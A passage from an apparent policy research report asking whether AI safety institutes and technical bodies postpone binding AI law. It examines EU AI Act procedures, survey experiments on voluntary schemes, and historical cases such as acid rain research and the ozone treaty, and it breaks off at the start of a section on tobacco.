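The mapping shows ten institutes without powers and very few binding duties, but it can't establish that governments set up institutes in place of laws. It describes the law on a single date, so it doesn't track whether a government with a bill dropped it after founding an institute. Schwab and colleagues write that Britain, Canada, Japan and others built capacity first and deferred obligations, but calling them deferred implies that obligations were on their way. Their Canadian expert attributed the country's preference for sector-by-sector rules to the government's wish to commercialise AI, which would have discouraged a general law even without an institute.

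The paper's lists allow a rough comparison. Four of the eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body (the EU, France, Germany and South Korea) are covered by a binding law that requires model developers to evaluate their models. None of the nine jurisdictions without such a body is. If institutes reliably displaced laws, we would expect the opposite. But this is weak evidence, because France and Germany get the duty from EU law, which leaves only two separate statutes. Governments able to staff an institute may also be better able to draft a statute.

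Bills also stall in countries without an evaluation body. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, none of which appears in the list of jurisdictions with such a body, have all drafted laws that would require evaluations. None had passed its bill by the end of July 2026, and Brazil's had been pending since 2023. Experts on Chile pointed to opposition from academics, companies and civil society, and to a new administration that did not support the bill.

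Incident reporting is another way to check whether unfinished technical work delays binding rules, because it needs much less of that work than compulsory testing does. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions has a binding duty in force that requires model providers to report serious AI incidents. That includes Britain and Japan, which have institutes, and Korea, which has an evaluation law. Someone would still have to define which incidents count, but unfinished tests can hardly explain why all three lack such a duty. A general reluctance to bind developers seems a likelier cause.

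### Harmonised standards

Technical work has more ways to acquire legal effect in the EU than anywhere else. The EU's AI Act imposes duties directly and leaves much of the detail to technical documents. One group of duties covers high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. Another covers general-purpose models. Article 55 adds further duties for general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk", including adversarial testing, which means trying to make the model misbehave.

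Suppose the Act requires a high-risk system to be suitably accurate but gives no figure. Under Article 40, a standard can fill that gap in four steps:

1. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write a standard.
2. Their committees, chiefly JTC 21, negotiate and adopt one.
3. The Commission checks whether the text accurately reflects the law.
4. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal.

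From then on, a company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that a regulator must assume the company has met the requirement and needs evidence to the contrary before acting against it. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, so following a standard on accuracy would not help a company accused of using bad training data.

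The Commission decides whether a standard gets this status, and it may reject one that misstates the law. Once it has cited the standard, regulators cannot simply disregard the presumption. Companies may ignore the standard, but then they must show by other means that they comply.

If the committee never finishes, nobody gets the presumption, but the duty in the Act still applies. A company would have to work out what "suitably accurate" means, and a regulator could later disagree. That uncertainty gives companies a good argument for postponing the duty, but the missing standard does not postpone it automatically. When the standards for high-risk systems ran late, EU lawmakers had to amend the Act in July 2026 to move the dates. The postponement was legally a political decision, even if the state of the technical work prompted it.

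The European Commission's *General FAQ* gave 2026 as the expected year for the first AI standards, which the Commission would then review. Schwab and colleagues found that no harmonised standard existed yet for general-purpose models.

### Common specifications

The Act contains a remedy for a standards committee that fails to deliver. The Commission can write the technical rules itself, as "common specifications", and a company that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *Article 41* lists the conditions. The Commission must first have requested a standard, and then at least one of these things must be true:

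- no standards organisation accepted the request;
- the standard missed its deadline;
- it does not protect fundamental rights well enough;
- it does not match what the Commission asked for.

In addition, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a suitable standard, and the Commission must not expect to publish one within a reasonable period. The article doesn't define "reasonable", and a committee that is always a few months from finishing could keep the Commission from stepping in.

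If the conditions hold, the Commission may adopt common specifications, but it doesn't have to. To do so, it informs the EU's standards committee, consults an advisory forum and puts its draft to a committee of national representatives. Common specifications constrain companies somewhat more than a harmonised standard does, because a company that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. When the Commission cites a standard on the same subject, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

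Article 41 therefore gives the EU a way to stop unfinished technical work from delaying a rule, but does not guarantee that the EU will use it. If the standards committee fails and the Commission does nothing, companies are in the same position as under Article 40, with a duty but no official account of how to meet it.

### Codes of practice

In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the Act, the French, German and Italian governments opposed imposing untested norms on foundation models, the large models on which other AI products are built. They proposed codes of conduct for the time being, which would have replaced binding rules with a softer scheme. The final Act keeps binding duties and uses codes of practice to explain how providers can meet them.

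Under Article 56, the AI Office and a board of national representatives assess whether a code adequately covers the duties on general-purpose models and publish the result. If they consider the code adequate, a provider that signs it may rely on it to demonstrate compliance. A provider can reject a chapter but loses that benefit for the subjects the chapter covers, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

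This help is weaker than a presumption of conformity, which Article 40 reserves for standards cited in the Official Journal. The version of Article 56 in *Article 56 codes of practice* also lets the Commission give a code "general validity" throughout the EU, but Schwab and colleagues report that the July 2026 amendment deleted that power on the grounds that codes "have limited legal effect". The code's detailed provisions on catastrophic risks therefore apply only to companies that choose to sign it. A company that refuses is still subject to Article 55, which is much more general.

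Drafters cannot impose a code on anyone, because the officials who assess it may find it inadequate. *Article 56* of the Act required codes to be ready by 2 May 2025. If no code could be completed by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office judged it inadequate, the Commission could set common rules through an implementing act, but it did not have to. The Commission has the same discretion over common specifications. It did not need this fallback for general-purpose models because it endorsed a code for them.

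### Alerts from the scientific panel

The EU's scientific panel comes closest to an AI safety panel in the ordinary sense. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* describes it as an advisory body of 60 independent experts. The panel can start a legal procedure by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning about a particular model, but it can't give companies orders.

The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk. Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025) reproduces the rules requiring the AI Office to evaluate an alert and process it within two weeks. If the panel submits a complete alert on 1 March, with evidence that a model gives usable help in making a chemical weapon, the Office must launch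 measures or close the alert by 15 March.

The panel can thus force officials to consider a warning but cannot determine what they do about it. Officials must likewise answer the US National Transportation Safety Board's recommendations but may reject them. Under Article 90 of the Act, the Commission "may" use its powers. The Act's recitals, which explain the law but do not create duties, use the stronger wording that alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 163*).

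If the Commission goes ahead, it can begin by demanding documents. The European Commission's *Article 91* also lets the panel ask the Commission to obtain information the panel needs for its own work, and the Commission may do so if access is necessary and proportionate. Supplying false or incomplete information can lead to a fine.

The AI Office can then test the model itself, or the Commission can appoint outside experts to do so, including members of the panel. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the provider must give access or face a fine. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, specifies that this access can include source code, hosting infrastructure and the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Evaluators may receive every level of access that the provider's employees have, and the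 Commission may make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

Article 93 of the Act allows the Commission to request that a provider reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply with these requests. If the provider offers suitable commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding.

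How much technical work must be done before the European Commission can act depends on the measure. According to the Commission's *Article 93*, it can request risk-reducing measures if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A slow evaluation could therefore delay such a request, and Articles 92 and 93 set no deadline for finishing one. Article 93 does not require this finding for restricting or recalling a model; these measures only have to be "necessary and appropriate". If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the July 2026 rules let the Commission act even earlier, keeping a model off the market on preliminary evidence that the provider has broken the Act.

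The Commission also does not have to wait for the panel. Article 92 mentions evaluations "in particular" after an alert, which leaves room for evaluations without one, so a silent or deadlocked panel would not prevent an investigation. For a while, though, the panel mattered more than the Act's text suggests. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts for a year because the Act delayed its full investigative powers until August 2026.

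### From no consequence to an automatic duty

None of these European procedures lets a technical body impose a duty on a developer without a further decision by officials. The closest thing to an automatic duty is in Article 51 of the Act, under which a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have the capabilities that bring it under the systemic-risk rules. The provider can try to rebut this presumption, but no panel has to agree first that the model is dangerous. Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a severity test, which requires expert judgement.

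The table ranks technical bodies by what the law attaches to their findings, with the computation threshold added for comparison.

| Source of the finding | Who decides what follows | Legal consequence |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Consortium | Nobody: it does not judge particular products | None |
| UK AISI | Ministers and the developers themselves | None; either may act on the advice or ignore it |
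| EU scientific panel | AI Office | The Office must process an alert within two weeks, but may close it |
| Drafters of an EU code of practice | AI Office and national representatives | If they find the code adequate, signatories may use it to demonstrate compliance |
| JTC 21 | European Commission | Once the Commission cites a standard, companies that follow it enjoy a presumption of conformity |
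| EU AI Office, when it evaluates a model | European Commission, of which the Office is part | The Commission may request changes, restrict the model or have it withdrawn, and can fine a provider that refuses |
| Count of the computation used in training | Nobody, unless the provider contests the result | Above 10²⁵ operations, the EU's systemic-risk duties apply by presumption |

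## Survey experiments on voluntary schemes and support for regulation

Most of the technical findings described so far create no duty for developers, so a duty would have to come from a new law. According to the theory of pre-emption, voluntary action by companies can weaken the demand for such a law. Researchers can test this fairly directly by describing a voluntary scheme to people and asking whether they still want government regulation.

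### Voluntary schemes and strict environmental rules

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports survey experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials in the United States. *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reproduces the questions, which covered six environmental issues. Respondents first read a short case for and against a strict rule, such as a ban on selling bluefin tuna, and said whether the government should adopt it. They were then asked to suppose that every company in the industry had voluntarily agreed to some restraint, and answered the same question again. In another version, only half the companies had agreed. The researchers also varied how much the companies did, using a "shallow" and a "deep" scheme for each issue.

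| Strict rule | Shallow scheme | Deep scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Ban sales of bluefin tuna | No fishing in 20% of the tuna's waters | No fishing in 40% |
| Require new cars to get 60 miles per gallon by 2020 | 40 miles per gallon | 50 miles per gallon |
| Ban genetically modified foods | Label them from 2020 | Label them from 2014 |
| Ban neonicotinoid insecticides | Train farmers to use them safely | Also stop selling them for crops that attract bees |
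| Ban plastic containers for prepackaged food and drink | 30% recycled content | 70% recycled content |
| Ban wind turbines where birds may be at risk | 25% fewer bird deaths | 60% fewer bird deaths |

Some of the shallow schemes required very little of companies. Federal standards already required carmakers to reach an average of 38 to 39 miles per gallon by 2020 across cars and light trucks. A promise of 40 was therefore close to the legal requirement, although it applied to every car and the standard applied only to the average. Insecticide makers already had to print instructions for protecting bees on their labels, so free training went only slightly further.

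Some of the activists were connected with the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group. In late 2013, 2,374 of them completed the survey, and the researchers offered the society a dollar for each one. The other activists had signed an online petition on climate change. The researchers emailed 10,710 signatories, and 16% clicked through. The activists were unusually committed, which makes them a hard test for the theory.

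Even relatively modest schemes made all three groups less inclined to seek the stricter rule. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. The responses of activists and officials matter beyond their numbers because activists would run any campaign for a law, and officials can drop a rule without any change in public opinion.

The companies didn't necessarily fool anyone. Suppose turbines kill 1,000 birds a year in the areas a ban would cover. Without a voluntary scheme, the ban would save all 1,000. After the deep scheme, it would save only the remaining 400, while giving up just as much wind power. A sensible person could favour the ban in the first case and oppose it in the second.

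The same arithmetic shows why participation should be considered separately. If half the companies, with half the turbines, cut deaths at their turbines by 60%, 700 of the 1,000 birds still die. If all the companies cut deaths by 25%, 750 die. The first scheme protects more birds, but it leaves some companies doing nothing, and people may want a law chiefly to deal with those companies. An industry that wants to avoid a ban might therefore do better to get every company to do a little.

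Two features of the questions probably make voluntary schemes look more powerful than they are in practice. Respondents had to assume that companies kept their commitments, so their answers could not reflect doubts about compliance. The survey also offered only the strict law, so it could not record that someone who stopped supporting a ban on plastic containers might have supported a law requiring 70% recycled content.

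### When company action raises support for a law

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, asked about laws that would require every company to do what some already do, with examples such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. They started from two competing hypotheses. A company's new policy might lead people to conclude that the private sector is handling the problem, or it might make them see a problem they hadn't recognized before and want the government to deal with it.

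In Dana and Nadler's two studies, announcements of changed corporate practices could increase support for legislation. The effect differed with people's political orientation, so company action does not necessarily build support. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators might use corporate endorsements when they explain a bill to the public.

Companies sometimes want their voluntary measures to lead to tougher regulation. Dana and Nadler cite theoretical work in which a firm adopts costly measures for this purpose, because the regulation will hurt its rivals more than it hurts the firm.

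Dana and Nadler asked about a different kind of law than Malhotra and colleagues did, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. In the earlier table, every voluntary scheme is weaker than the strict rule and so is a cheaper substitute for it. In Dana and Nadler's studies, the law would require a practice that the company has already adopted, which is decent evidence that other companies can afford it.

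If this explanation is right (neither team tested it), voluntary testing of AI models might help a bill that makes the same tests compulsory, since developers can hardly call tests they already run unworkable. But it might hurt a bill that would ban or license the most dangerous models, because testing looks like a milder way to handle the danger. In that case, the government would end up with a weaker rule than it might have adopted.

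### Who should write the rules for AI

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each. Respondents took part in a conjoint experiment, choosing between invented options that differed in several features. A computer picked the features at random, so the researchers could calculate how much each one changed the chance that people chose an option, averaged over the other features.

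Here each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on its use in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals varied in purpose (strengthening people's safety or strengthening innovation), in who would develop them (government authorities or technology firms) and in where they would apply (nationally or internationally).

A safety purpose raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12.5 percentage points. Having technology firms develop the proposal instead of the government lowered that chance by 2.9 points. The results vary widely by country.

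| Country | Safety instead of innovation | Technology firms instead of government |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22.2 points | −5.2 points |
| Germany | +21.0 | −5.7 |
| United States | +16.8 | −2.8 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | +3.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | +2.6 |
| India | +3.0 | −1.6 |
| China | +1.3 | −10.5 |

The estimates on safety in India and China, and on technology firms in India and South Africa, are too imprecise to rule out no effect. People clearly preferred government rules for policing and warfare, but for the workplace they had no clear preference.

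On these figures, people care much more about what a rule is for than who writes it. In Lundgren and Tallberg's model, the chance of choosing a national safety proposal from technology firms is about 53%, against 44% for a national innovation proposal from the government. A company scheme that people believe is about safety could therefore be quite popular, as the theory of pre-emption requires.

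The preference for government may be weaker than the average suggests. It was about 4 points stronger in the second set of comparisons, and 3 points stronger in the third, than in the first. With an overall average of 2.9 points, this implies a preference of only around half a point in the first set. People may have worked out what they thought as they went along, or the repetition may have drawn their attention to a feature they would otherwise have ignored. The preference for safety showed no clear change across the sets.

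Lundgren and Tallberg compared respondents who had a high income, a high level of education and a professional or managerial job with respondents who had none of these. The first group's preference for government rules was 8.6 points stronger, while its preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker. This comparison was exploratory, meaning it was not planned in advance. Politicians and senior officials mostly belong to the first group, so public averages may be a poor guide to their views.

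The experiment doesn't separate voluntary rules from binding ones, which is its main limitation for the question of postponement. The introduction described one option as "private self-regulation by technology firms", but no proposal specified whether companies would have to comply or what would happen if they didn't. The experiment also didn't tell participants about any existing voluntary scheme, so the results can't show whether such a scheme changes people's views.

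### Polls on required and voluntary review

American pollsters have asked about compulsion more directly. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Respondents chose between letting companies decide whether to submit advanced models for federal government testing before release and requiring them to do so. They preferred the requirement by 65% to 22%, with the rest unsure. Republicans preferred it by 62% to 24% and Democrats by 70% to 19%. Only half of voters under 35 chose it, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

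The institute that sponsored the June survey has an interest in its result. *New Polling* describes part of the institute's work as educating policymakers and the public about the urgency of the subject, and presents the survey as evidence that a majority supports binding oversight. The institute also wrote the questions. Respondents came from opt-in online panels, and the margin of error is 4.2 points. These are reasons to doubt the exact size of the lead, but the error would have to be very large to account for all 43 points.

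Other polls have found similar results. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,690 adults in which 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment and 80% supported a federal power to block a risky one. Respondents were also suspicious of rules drafted by the industry, which 43% thought were mainly meant to benefit the companies and 9% thought were mainly meant to protect the public. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) covers a poll by the group Americans for Responsible Innovation in which 71% preferred mandatory testing and 17% preferred voluntary testing.

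How strongly people hold these views is less certain. The AI Policy Institute also asked whether the government or the companies should lead on safety standards, and respondents chose the government by 62% to 24%, or about 72% to 28% among those with an opinion. Lundgren and Tallberg found a much weaker preference in the United States. When two of their proposals differed on who would develop the rules, people chose the government's version only about 52 or 53 times in 100, after adjusting for pairs in which both proposals had the same rule-maker. The institute's question spelled out that companies would judge their own compliance, which makes that option less attractive. But the conjoint experiment also made people weigh who develops the rules against other things they cared about, and much of the preference for government disappeared.

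In the institute's survey, support for a strict rule also depended on the alternative. Asked to choose between a temporary ban on more powerful AI and no regulation, 63% chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21% did. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to meet safety and other requirements.

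This can happen without anyone changing their mind. Someone who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least will pick the ban when the only alternative is no regulation, but will pick standards when they are also offered. Still, a legislature considering a moderate bill can expect less pressure for a drastic one. The moderate option in these questions was mandatory, so the figures are not evidence that a voluntary scheme would have the same effect.

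### From stated support to a law

A better test for AI would tell a random half of respondents about a voluntary testing scheme, tell the other half nothing, and ask everyone whether they want a law. The difference between the halves would be the effect of hearing about the scheme. None of the AI surveys above reports that comparison. The AI Policy Institute came close by accident when it told respondents, just before asking about required review, that the federal government was already working with major AI companies to test models before release. Respondents still preferred required review, so knowing about voluntary testing evidently doesn't eliminate support for a requirement. But every respondent read the statement, so the survey can't show whether it raised or lowered support.

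Even a sizeable effect on voters might not delay a law. Suppose voluntary testing had persuaded 10 of every 100 voters to switch from supporting required review to supporting voluntary review. Without the scheme, support for required review would have been 75% instead of 65%, which is a majority either way. The United States has no federal statute requiring such a review despite that majority, so a lack of public support is probably not the main obstacle. Polls also don't measure whether people would campaign for the law or change their vote over it. Pre-emption could work by making a few thousand activists, or a few dozen officials, lose interest, and the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues give more cause for worry about this than any of the AI polls give for reassurance.

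Applying the environmental experiments to AI institutes requires a further assumption, because the experiments concerned company pledges and the institutes are government bodies. An institute could reassure people more than a pledge would, or its publications could alarm them, but none of these surveys measured either effect.

All five leading American developers have joined voluntary federal testing. This level of participation resembles the experimental condition in which voluntary schemes most reduced support for strict rules. But respondents in those experiments had to assume that companies kept their word, and the public has less reason to make that assumption about AI developers, given the reported refusals to UK AISI.

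## Evidence from other fields on commissions and research programmes

Ministers have handed awkward subjects to commissions for well over a century, and researchers have compiled some counts of what governments did afterwards. These counts are patchy and come mostly from Britain and the United States.

### Why governments appoint commissions

Political scientists have long suspected that governments appoint commissions partly to delay decisions. Aucoin (1990), in *Contributions of Commissions of Inquiry to Policy Analysis*, gave three reasons for appointing one. The first was that the government can postpone a decision without being criticised for doing nothing. The others were that a commission gives interest groups and the public a hearing that ministers don't control, and that it produces official but independent analysis. Aucoin thought that even a commission set up as an excuse keeps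 its subject on the agenda. However, he was generalising from Canadian practice, and he acknowledged that nobody had systematically evaluated what commissions contribute.

The closest thing to a census of commissions is the political scientist Thomas Wolanin's list of 99 advisory commissions that US presidents appointed between 1945 and 1973. He ranked five purposes by how often they applied. *Commissions and Public Land Policies* (Hagenstein, 1977) reports that working out what to do was the most common purpose and managing or avoiding an issue was the least common. The ranking may understate avoidance, since presidents rarely put on record that they wanted to avoid an issue.

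Sulitzeanu-Kenan's *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (2010) statistically compares British crises that led to an inquiry with a random selection of those that did not. Short-term blame avoidance, media attention and the government's popularity all strongly influenced the decision to appoint an inquiry. This gives decent support to the cynical account of ministers' motives, at least for inquiries into past disasters. The study deliberately excludes commissions that advise on future policy, the kind that most AI panels resemble.

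Politicians who set up an inquiry to make people lose interest in a problem may not succeed. In Britain this tactic is called kicking the problem into the long grass. In *Scything the grass*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2007) tested whether it works, using 40 events between 1984 and 2003, of which 18 led to a public inquiry and 22 did not. He counted newspaper articles about each event for eight weeks. Coverage fell steeply in both groups, and the difference in the rate of decline was too small to distinguish from chance.

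An earlier version of his comparison seemed to confirm the long-grass theory, but the effect disappeared once he chose comparison events that had also started with heavy coverage. Events that led to an inquiry began with more coverage, and heavily covered events lose coverage fastest whatever the government does. Observers may have made the same mistake, crediting the inquiry with a decline that would have happened anyway. Still, eight weeks is short compared with an inquiry that lasts for years, 40 events may be too few to detect a modest effect, and newspaper coverage is a poor measure of what Parliament did.

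Later research hasn't settled whether public inquiries delay action. Goodwin, Clarry and colleagues (2025), in *What we do and do not know about public inquiries*, reviewed 57 studies. They report a common observation that inquiries delay action while giving the impression of it, but also that some scholars dispute this, partly because public hearings can keep a subject at the top of the news.

### How long commissions take and what governments do with the advice

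The Institute for Government's *The lost world of royal commissions* lists 37 royal commissions, the most formal kind of British advisory body, set up since 1945. Four never reported, and 20 of the other 33 took at least two years to produce a first report. The prime minister Harold Wilson appointed at least ten royal commissions, although he complained that they "take minutes and waste years".

Public inquiries take longer still, and will often outlast the minister who appoints them. Those that reported in the five years or so before November 2024 had lasted nearly five years on average, according to Solicitors Journal's *Public inquiries*. The inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire took seven years. In that time, Britain had five prime ministers and the responsible department had seven secretaries of state (McKee, Pannell and Norris, 2025, *Public inquiries*).

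How often governments act on a commission's advice depends heavily on how one counts. Wolanin found that major recommendations from 58% of the presidential commissions he examined took effect through legislation or administrative action. McKee and colleagues cite a review of 29 British inquiries that found the authorities had adopted 302 of more than 1,400 recommendations, or about a fifth.

These figures are compatible. Suppose ten commissions make 20 recommendations each, and the government adopts four of each commission's recommendations, including an important one. Wolanin's method gives a success rate of 100%, and the British method gives 20%. Neither method shows what would have happened on the same subjects without a commission.

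A commission's influence seems to depend a good deal on its subject. A royal commission on criminal procedure, appointed in 1977, reported in 1981 and led directly to a law on police powers in 1984 and an independent prosecution service in 1985. By contrast, the proposals of a 1999 commission on the House of Lords are still in dispute, and the government rejected those of a 1997 commission on care for the elderly, largely because of the cost. The Institute for Government observes that commissions have had less influence in highly disputed areas. That fits the earlier argument that expert advice speeds up a law only when a lack of knowledge is delaying it. Even on criminal procedure, the first statute came seven years after the commission was appointed.

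### Political timing in American rule-making

Unlike advisory commissions, American regulatory agencies write binding rules. *Handmaidens of the Legislature* shows that these agencies routinely take years, and sometimes decades, to issue the regulations that follow from a statute. The usual explanations for the delay are cumbersome procedure and bureaucratic incompetence, but agencies can also blame the difficulty of the subject.

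Potter's *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017) tests a different explanation on more than 11,000 rules from 150 bureaus. It uses event history analysis to estimate how an agency's chance of finishing a pending rule at a given time depends on conditions at that time. Potter found that agencies rush to lock in rules when the political climate is favourable and wait when it is unfavourable, in case it improves. Her results also count against the innocent explanation that officials simply work harder on the slower rules.

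This makes technical difficulty a doubtful explanation for delay. Suppose an agency drafts two rules on chemical exposure, each of which needs 12 months of laboratory work. It issues the first after 14 months under a friendly Congress. A hostile majority then takes over, and the second rule takes 30 months. The laboratory work accounts for 12 months of each delay but none of the 16-month difference. If asked about the second rule, the agency could truthfully say that the subject is complicated and some studies are incomplete, and only a comparison with the first rule would show that something else held it up.

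Potter's finding is an average, so it can't show that any particular delay was political. Agencies delay some rules because they are waiting for data. Even political delay isn't always motivated by hostility to regulation. In *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay*, Potter describes timing as a way for officials to resist pressure to change their rules, so an agency may be holding back a strict rule until it is likely to survive. The finding applies more directly to the regulators and ministries that safety institutes advise than to the institutes themselves, which don't write rules.

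*Deadlines in Administrative Law* reports that deadlines generally make American agencies act faster, but that the effect is modest. Agencies with a deadline are also more likely to issue "interim final" rules, which skip the usual step of consulting the public first.

### Acid rain

Coal-fired power stations emit sulphur dioxide, which forms acid in the atmosphere that falls in rain and snow, often hundreds of miles away. By the late 1970s researchers had linked acid lakes in the north-eastern United States and south-eastern Canada to emissions from the American Midwest. In June 1980 Congress set up a ten-year research programme, the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP), to study the problem and recommend what to do. Two months later the United States and Canada agreed to negotiate a treaty on air pollution.

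Riordan recounts in *Acid Deposition* how the negotiations broke down in 1982. He took part for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and managed some of the research. Both sides' scientists agreed that sulphur from the air had acidified some lakes, perhaps a few hundred in the United States and about 100 in Canada. The Canadians wanted to extrapolate to the thousands of unsampled lakes and to conclude that a limit of 20 kilograms of sulphate per hectare per year would protect all but the most sensitive lakes. The Americans replied that the sampled lakes might not be typical, and that some Scandinavian lakes could turn acid at half that level.

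Congress was stuck as well. Members from New England and New York wanted power stations to cut their emissions. President Reagan and members from several Midwestern coal states objected that this might cost $4 billion a year and called for more research before any decision.

*Acid Rain* (1987), an audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, gives some support to the view that the programme served as a reason to wait. GAO reported that annual spending rose from about $17 million in fiscal 1982 to about $86 million in fiscal 1987, for a total of roughly $303 million. By the end of the decade, total spending exceeded $500 million. The programme had promised assessments of its overall results in 1985, 1987 and 1989. It had spent $6.7 million on preparing them by the end of fiscal 1985, when a new director of research decided to rework the first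 one. That assessment slipped to spring 1986, then to June 1987, and came out late in 1987.

The programme also had to report to Congress by 15 January each year, with any recommendations it had developed. Four of its first five annual reports came out five to 13 months late, and none of the five recommended a policy. Officials blamed the delays on a staff shortage and the number of reviewers (59 officials from 12 agencies, plus four presidential appointees, for the 1985 report). They said the science was too uncertain for recommendations. The law also required the programme to evaluate economic effects, but the programme cut back that work.

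Riordan gives a more favourable account. He argues that politics had already reached a stalemate and that the two sides could agree on research. Supporters of controls set three conditions for accepting this. Opponents had to show why a particular gap in knowledge mattered for policy, the research had to have a reasonable prospect of greatly reducing the uncertainty within five to ten years, and somebody had to pay for it. The programme then expanded to meet these conditions. In 1984, for example, it began surveying a representative sample of lakes to address the question that had divided the Americans and the Canadians. These terms were much better than an open-ended call for evidence, but they included no commitment about what Congress would do with the answers.

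Janetos, who helped to manage the research at the EPA from the mid-1980s, gives a mixed assessment of whether the money was well spent in *Lessons Learned From the Acid Deposition Research Experience*. The programme established how far the damage extended, and understanding the atmosphere made it possible to recommend specific targets, timetables and emission caps. But most of the money had already gone into atmospheric science by the time policymakers were asking how much damage there was and whether it would get worse. He writes that the technical details of the vast majority of that work never significantly entered the debate on the law.

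President George H. W. Bush proposed controls in 1989 and signed them into law on 15 November 1990. They aimed to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by about ten million tons a year, roughly half, through a cap and tradable permits. Congress was already debating the bills in early 1990 when Kulp, the former director who had reworked the first assessment, wrote in *Acid Rain* that the programme would publish its final assessment later that year. He thought the research showed negligible to modest damage, with no significant increase likely for half a century at current levels. He wanted a cheaper strategy than what he called a "crash effort".

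Congress passed the large cut regardless, so legislators had probably not just been waiting for scientific evidence that justified acting. The political changes fit the timing better. Bush replaced Reagan in January 1989, and in the same month George Mitchell of Maine, a state downwind of the pollution, replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, as Senate majority leader.

Other governments with access to much the same published science acted sooner. In 1985 Canada and many European countries signed a protocol to cut sulphur emissions by 30% by 1993, but the United States did not sign. Reagan would probably have blocked new controls until 1989 even without a research programme. NAPAP gave opponents a respectable argument and may have lengthened the delay, but the dates suggest it wasn't the main cause.

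### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. The EPA suggested a limit on total production in 1980, but the idea made no progress under Reagan. For several years, then, ozone policy looked much like acid rain policy.

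The difference came in September 1987, when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. It committed industrial countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs and then halve it by 1998. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two years earlier, but researchers had not yet firmly established that CFCs were causing it. Governments made a binding decision under uncertainty and wrote expert panels into the same treaty to help them revise it. The procedure, in Articles 2 and 6 of the Protocol, works like this:

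1. From 1990 onwards, governments must reassess the controls at least every four years.
2. At least a year before each reassessment they convene panels of experts, who must report within a year. The panels cover the science, the environmental effects, and technology and economics.
3. A government that wants a tighter limit submits a proposal, which the treaty's secretariat circulates at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
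4. The meeting tries to reach consensus. If it can't, a two-thirds majority can adopt the change, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
5. The new limit, called an adjustment, binds every party, including any that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after official notification, and no national parliament has to ratify it.

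This shortcut works only for substances the treaty already covers. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

The panels delivered their first reports in 1989, and governments used both routes at a meeting in London in June 1990. They adjusted the CFC limits from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out by 2000, and they adopted an amendment that added other chemicals, including carbon tetrachloride. The adjustment took effect in March 1991 and the amendment in August 1992, 17 months later. Ratification can explain the gap, but the science can't, because the same experts had informed both decisions. In 1992 governments used the adjustment procedure again to bring the CFC phase-out in industrial countries forward to 1996.

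Several other factors helped the procedure work. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making them. Substitutes were being developed. The London meeting also created a fund to help developing countries comply, with up to $240 million for its first three years. The panels can only advise, and governments would not have used the procedure if they hadn't wanted tighter limits, but it removed most of the wait between agreeing on a limit and being bound by it.

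### Tobacco

American cigarette companies faced a crisis in late 1953, after experiments showed that tar from cigarette smoke caused tumours in mice. On 4 January 1954 most of the large manufacturers published an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to support research into smoking and health, and announced that a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, would organise it. The committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, spent roughly $300 million over four decades.

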